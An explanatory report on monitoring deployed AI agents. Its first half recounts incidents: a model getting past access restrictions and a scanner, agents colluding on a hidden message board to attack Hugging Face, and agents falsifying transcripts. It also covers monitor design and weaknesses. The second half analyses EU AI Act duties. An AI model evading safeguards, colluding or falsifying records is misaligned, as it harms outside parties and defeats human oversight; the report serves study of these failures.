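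One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model doing the task had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's rules for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

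In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked one attempt, the model found a way around it. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is not enough for such models, which is also the argument for rules that depend on an agent's execution path. In this case, though, the model's own words were a simpler signal, since it told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner.

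OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been worse at this during long tasks. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm is false. However, a user who wants the task finished has a reason to resume the session even when the alarm is correct.

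To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. These are the company's own findings, and it gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of tasks. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards after studying similar failures, so the test doesn't show how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

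The label "low severity" partly reflects luck. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it tried to end every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. In another, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. A company that graded incidents by what the agent attempted might have rated both as more severe.

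OpenAI then restored limited access. In the several weeks to 20 July, it observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in this deployment. That day, its security staff found evidence that agents in a separate set of evaluations, which had no such monitor, might have attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and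 files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

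The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, was also involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data.

### Who noticed what, and when

Staff or software at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the attack:

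| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | No record that anyone did | None |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both | No escalation to the leaders who later handled the July alarm |
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network | A security tool, then staff who traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
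| 4–5 July | A shared software service failed under heavy use by agents | Monitoring software, then incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew credentials and fixed known flaws; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No record that anyone did | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July | On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
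| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | A security tool | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the attack |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the tool raised an alarm, and staff correctly traced it to agents that were using a message board. They then let the evaluation continue, a decision that a more sensitive monitor would not have changed.

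The response on 5 July was much stronger, but the team treated the problem as a compromised server. The repairs happened to erase the message board. The response leaders did not know the board existed, although colleagues had seen it in May and June, so nobody addressed the agents' tendency to coordinate. The agents had a new board one day after the evaluations resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

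The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network set off the alarm on 19 July, but that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its involvement much later, or only from Hugging Face. Linking OpenAI to the attack took evidence from both companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another provider. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

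Investigators found other signals only when they went back through the records. OpenAI ran its newer monitors over a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both increased as training went on.

METR found about 20 million files and folders in the storage area that held the main message board. About 1.2 million of these were parts of messages or shared files. On first inspection, less than 5 per cent of the rest looked like normal use. A simple count of new files and folders might therefore have revealed a problem across the group that was hard to see in one agent's actions.

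### Would the missing monitors have helped?

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. These covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often frank. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. But by August OpenAI had studied the incident and used what it learned to make the monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so the claim has no independent confirmation.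 An alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the evaluation, which they chose not to do in June.

OpenAI also tested safeguards from its commercial products on the incident. One of these, auto-review, uses a second model to examine risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In another experiment, the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure.

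Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents, about seven would still have taken part. That could have been enough, since one agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with the others. But seven agents would have had far fewer partners to learn from, so this comparison is rough.

### Can a monitor rely on what agents report?

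A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. Research cited by Fortune (2026), including work at Anthropic, found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

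The record of actions can also be false. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had deliberately falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of them, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely to deceive people. This is only slightly reassuring for a company that relies on the logs, because a false entry would mislead its monitor whoever the agent meant to deceive.

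Agents can also misreport their work in more ordinary settings. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on a computer. The study describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

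The practical lesson is that monitoring software should check results somewhere the agent can't edit. If an agent says it has deleted a confidential email, for example, the software should look in the mailbox. The study did not measure how many of these failures a monitor would catch. Its eleven cases appear to be the ones Marín and Chaudhary used to assess RiskGate on paper.

Even with good records, working out what hundreds of agents did is expensive. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They estimate this used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case played down a plainly malicious action. METR expects some of their errors remain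 in its analysis.

### How monitoring changed afterwards

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced broader monitoring and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. In the new monitor, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions.

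OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the monitor first finds a problem. That would probably have been fast enough in July, since the agents took days to progress from a message board to the attack, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is about to delete a database. OpenAI says it eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases automatically.

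Under the new time limit, staff also need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the rule applies only to alarms that a person or system has rated as severe. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

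The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks.

Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents that write code and act on company systems. As Srikumar and Nguyen quote it, containing and overseeing these agents "will take increasingly costly measures". The roadmap is a plan, so it is not evidence of how well such monitoring works. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026 for two hours before it was detected.

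OpenAI paused training again in September and resumed it on 1 October, after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects it to agents that had probed government websites.

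Before resuming model training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the new training environment, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI fixed these flaws. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route.

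On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in an outside review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This closes the gap that left the July evaluations unmonitored. OpenAI now also trains these models without live internet access and evaluates how easily a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from each model's reasoning and actions.

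### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

An incident report can show that a failure is possible and where the controls were weak. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, shows that isolation alone does not always contain capable agents. But to estimate how often agents fail, a company needs to know how many failures occurred and how many comparable tasks the agents attempted.

Published cases leave out failures that nobody noticed or that companies kept to themselves. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 violations a year and publish every one they find. If the first company's monitor catches 90 per cent and the second's catches 10 per cent, they will report 900 and 100, and the company with the worse monitor will look nine times safer.

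The number of known incidents also rises when people look harder. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notifications show that the July count was too low, but not that the agents became worse in the autumn, since at least some of the increase came from the review itself.

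The number of tasks is just as uncertain. METR says OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the ExploitGym experiments. The 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, but only about 0.9 per cent of 80,000. Neither figure would be a good estimate of the risk from one agent working alone, because the agents influenced each other. For some purposes, it makes more sense to count the whole attack as one failure in one set of evaluations.

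These agents were also far from typical. They were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and many had impossible tasks. An agent that prepares quarterly reports with the usual safeguards would probably attack another company much less often, but it has many more opportunities to send a customer's data to the wrong person. The cases in *Agents of Chaos* are unrepresentative for a different reason, because the researchers were trying to find failures.

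A period without known incidents is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access to its long-running model, but it didn't publish the number of sessions. The monitor may also have missed cases. If it caught only half of the serious ones, OpenAI would need about twice as many sessions with no detected incident to reach the same conclusion.

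METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Such a log would make it easier to compare causes, but to calculate a failure rate, the companies would also have to record how many similar tasks ended without an incident and how thoroughly anyone had checked them.

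## What do laws and standards require of a running system?

The EU AI Act imposes duties that last as long as a high-risk AI system is in use. The company that supplies the system has to manage its risks, build in event logs and human oversight, and monitor it after release. The company that uses it has to watch how it works and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. For most high-risk systems these duties begin on 2 December 2027. The technical standards for meeting them are still in preparation, and the drafts leave out some problems specific to agents.

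### Which agents and which companies?

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents still fall under it because its definition of an AI system covers software that works with some autonomy and can influence its surroundings. Most of the continuing duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends more on its use than its design. For example, an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III). An agent that prepares quarterly reports probably isn't high-risk.

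General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under these guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. An office assistant that most customers use only to take minutes could therefore be high-risk if its terms don't rule out ranking job applicants.

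The Act divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines both terms. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built the agent for itself would be both. The developer of the underlying language model has separate duties.

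### When do the duties begin?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the changes, the delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. Many papers from before July 2026, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026 as the date the rules take effect.

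The regulation's explanation of the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 9, 12, 14 and 26. Article 72, on monitoring after release, is in a different part, so its formal start date may still be August 2026. But it can have little effect before the other rules apply, because the monitoring is meant to check the system's compliance with them.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply get a grace period, which ends if the provider makes a significant change to the design. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could stay outside the new requirements as long as its design didn't change significantly. That period may be short, because providers of agents often replace the language model or add tools. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new model by itself counts as a significant design change.

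### The duties applied to a recruitment agent

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | What this could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Reassess the risk of unfair rejections after each model update |
| 12, logs | Provider | Build in automatic recording of events | Record rankings, rejections, model versions and recruiters' corrections |
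| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Let recruiters question a ranking, reverse it or stop the agent |
| 26, use | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if necessary | Have a trained recruiter watch for unusual rejection rates |
| 72, monitoring after release | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Compare rejection rates across all the employers that use the agent |

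Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events relevant to finding risks, to the provider's monitoring and to the deployer's monitoring. The Act doesn't list these events for recruitment agents, so the provider has to decide which ones matter.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording on human oversight. The system's design must help overseers understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to override an output and halt the system "in a safe state". For the recruitment agent, a safe state might mean that all unfinished applications go to a recruiter. Stopping halfway through sending rejection emails would be unsafe if nobody knew which applicants had received one.

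Suppose the agent has been rejecting 30 per cent of applicants in every age group. After a model update, it rejects 60 per cent of those over 50 and still 30 per cent of the rest. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, if the employer has reason to think that the agent now presents a risk, it must suspend the agent. It must also tell the software firm and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. The case may also be a "serious incident", because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The employer would then have to inform the software firm immediately, and then the authority.

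An employer with only ten older applicants a year might never notice the change, since six rejections instead of three could easily be chance. The software firm could see it much sooner by combining data from 100 employers. Under Article 72, the provider is expected to look for such patterns, using data from deployers or other sources. But the article doesn't give the provider a general right to deployers' data, so the firm would do well to put data sharing in its contracts.

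The employer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If a rejected applicant complained after eight months, an employer that kept logs for only six might have no record of how the agent ranked them. The employer must also tell applicants that the agent makes or assists decisions about them. If the agent also handles internal promotions, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

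### Does every action need its own evidence of oversight?

*Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data, and could combine these permissions to steal it. The post therefore proposes that the governing software permit, deny or send for review every consequential action, and record the reason. It also proposes that each risk score come with a range. An overseer learns much more from a score of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 than from the same score with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

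The post is one person's opinion and points readers to Vaara, an open-source tool that does this kind of recording. Article 14 itself requires effective oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't mention evidence for each action, and the post concedes that the Act prescribes no technical architecture. The post also says that Article 14 binds deployers, but that article is a design requirement, and the deployer's duty to assign human overseers is in Article 26.

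Remy Wehrung, who replied to the post, thinks it should have started by asking why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He points out that regulators don't review every keystroke of every bank employee. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, answers that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to people for review. He argues that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders can't check the company's reasons for granting the permissions. The two largely agree that a company needs both sound reasons for the permissions and a record of what the agent did.

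For the recruitment agent, it would make sense to keep evidence of oversight for each decision about a person, such as a rejection, rather than for each step, such as opening a CV. If the agent takes 30 steps for each of 2,000 applicants, it performs 60,000 actions but makes only 2,000 rankings. Another Futurium post, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives an example of what this evidence might contain. A clinician overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the organisation has to show what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation and with what confidence.

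Kaptein and colleagues write that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It might not satisfy the wording either, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a reviewer with 60,000 requests could not do that.

### Standards and official guidance

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the Act's high-risk requirements. The subjects include risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but once the EU has listed one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Otherwise, the provider has to show directly that it complies with the Act's general wording.

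Nannini and colleagues examined the programme as it stood in January 2026, when only the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. Most of the drafts were confidential, so the paper often has to infer what they will require from the articles they are meant to implement. It identifies three gaps:

- agents that delegate work to other agents
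- memory that builds up between sessions and changes what an agent does
- agents that find and connect to new tools by themselves

The binding law goes slightly further on the first of these. The European Commission's *Article 72* page says a provider's monitoring must, "where relevant", analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems. If the recruitment agent receives summaries of CVs from another firm's agent, the provider should presumably check how mistakes in the summaries affect its rankings. The article doesn't say how to measure that effect or who is responsible when the other agent caused the mistake.

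The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made a template binding, but the 2026 amendments made it voluntary so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. Providers of recruitment agents will have three months between that deadline and the start of the high-risk rules.

Manufacturers of some agents already have other duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Nannini and colleagues think this covers a coding agent that customers install on their computers, but perhaps not one that runs purely as a web service. The 26 product-specific standards planned under that law cover browsers and password managers but not AI agents. The group drafting the browser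 standard agreed to leave out browsers with agent features because the technology was too new to standardise.

American guidance leaves a similar gap. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on managing model risk. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), the new version excludes generative and agentic AI, and the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. NIST's report on monitoring deployed systems imposes no duties.

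### Continuous monitoring or an annual audit?

The AI Act relies heavily on providers to check themselves. Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so the firm that sells the recruitment agent would do its own assessment and then its own monitoring. Authorities can investigate, but the articles on monitoring don't require a regular outside audit.

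Illinois SB 315, by contrast, provides for annual audits starting in 2028. Their weakness is delay, because a fault that is equally likely to begin on any day of the year will continue for an average of six months before the next audit. Some of the evidence may be gone by then, since a company that kept its logs for only six months, the EU minimum, would have none from the first half of the year to show an auditor in December.

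Auditors also have to work from samples. Suppose the recruitment agent makes 20,000 decisions a year and a fault affects 100 of them. An auditor who checks 200 decisions at random has about a 37 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. Monitoring software could check all 20,000 on the day they are made, but only for problems it is designed to recognise.

An outside auditor can examine the monitor as well as the agent by asking why a threshold is so high, planting test cases, and checking whether staff acted on alarms. An independent reviewer might have questioned OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let an evaluation continue after an alarm. But an annual review would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later, so a company with capable agents has good reason to use both outside audits and runtime monitoring.

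### Could a self-adjusting threshold require a new assessment?

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a paper about agents in credit decisions, cites a related rule in Article 43(4). For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The paper calls its use of this rule a design argument, not a compliance opinion.

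The definition makes some cases fairly easy to sort. Suppose the recruitment agent refers a rejection to a recruiter whenever its confidence is below 0.80. The threshold falls if recruiters keep agreeing with the agent and rises if they don't. The provider's documentation describes this rule and limits the threshold to between 0.75 and 0.90.

The provider planned the move from 0.80 to 0.78, so it should not require a new assessment. A fall to 0.60 would be outside the plan and would probably affect compliance with Article 14, because far fewer rejections would reach a person. A rise to 0.95 is less clear. The provider didn't plan it, but more rejections would go to recruiters, which might improve oversight or overwhelm them. The definition refers to whether compliance "is affected", without specifying whether an improvement counts.

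However, restricting the threshold to a documented range breaks the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, because a threshold that has to stop at 0.90 can't become as strict as necessary. The provider could deal with this by sending every rejection to a recruiter once the threshold reaches its limit, and by documenting that response too.

Foreseeing a change also has to mean more than writing "the threshold may vary", because a provider could otherwise avoid reassessment with wording vague enough to cover any change. A convincing plan would include the update rule, the data it uses, the permitted range and tests of the agent at both ends of that range. The log should record each change so that an authority can check whether the threshold stayed within the plan.

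Drift is more difficult, because the agent's behaviour can change without anyone altering its code or thresholds. The recruitment agent might remember which candidates recruiters liked and gradually start to favour graduates of three universities. Nannini and colleagues say that distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification is an unsolved problem for agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Article 12 supports this emphasis on tracing by requiring logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider could meet part of this duty by recording the agent's behaviour at the time of the assessment as a fixed baseline.
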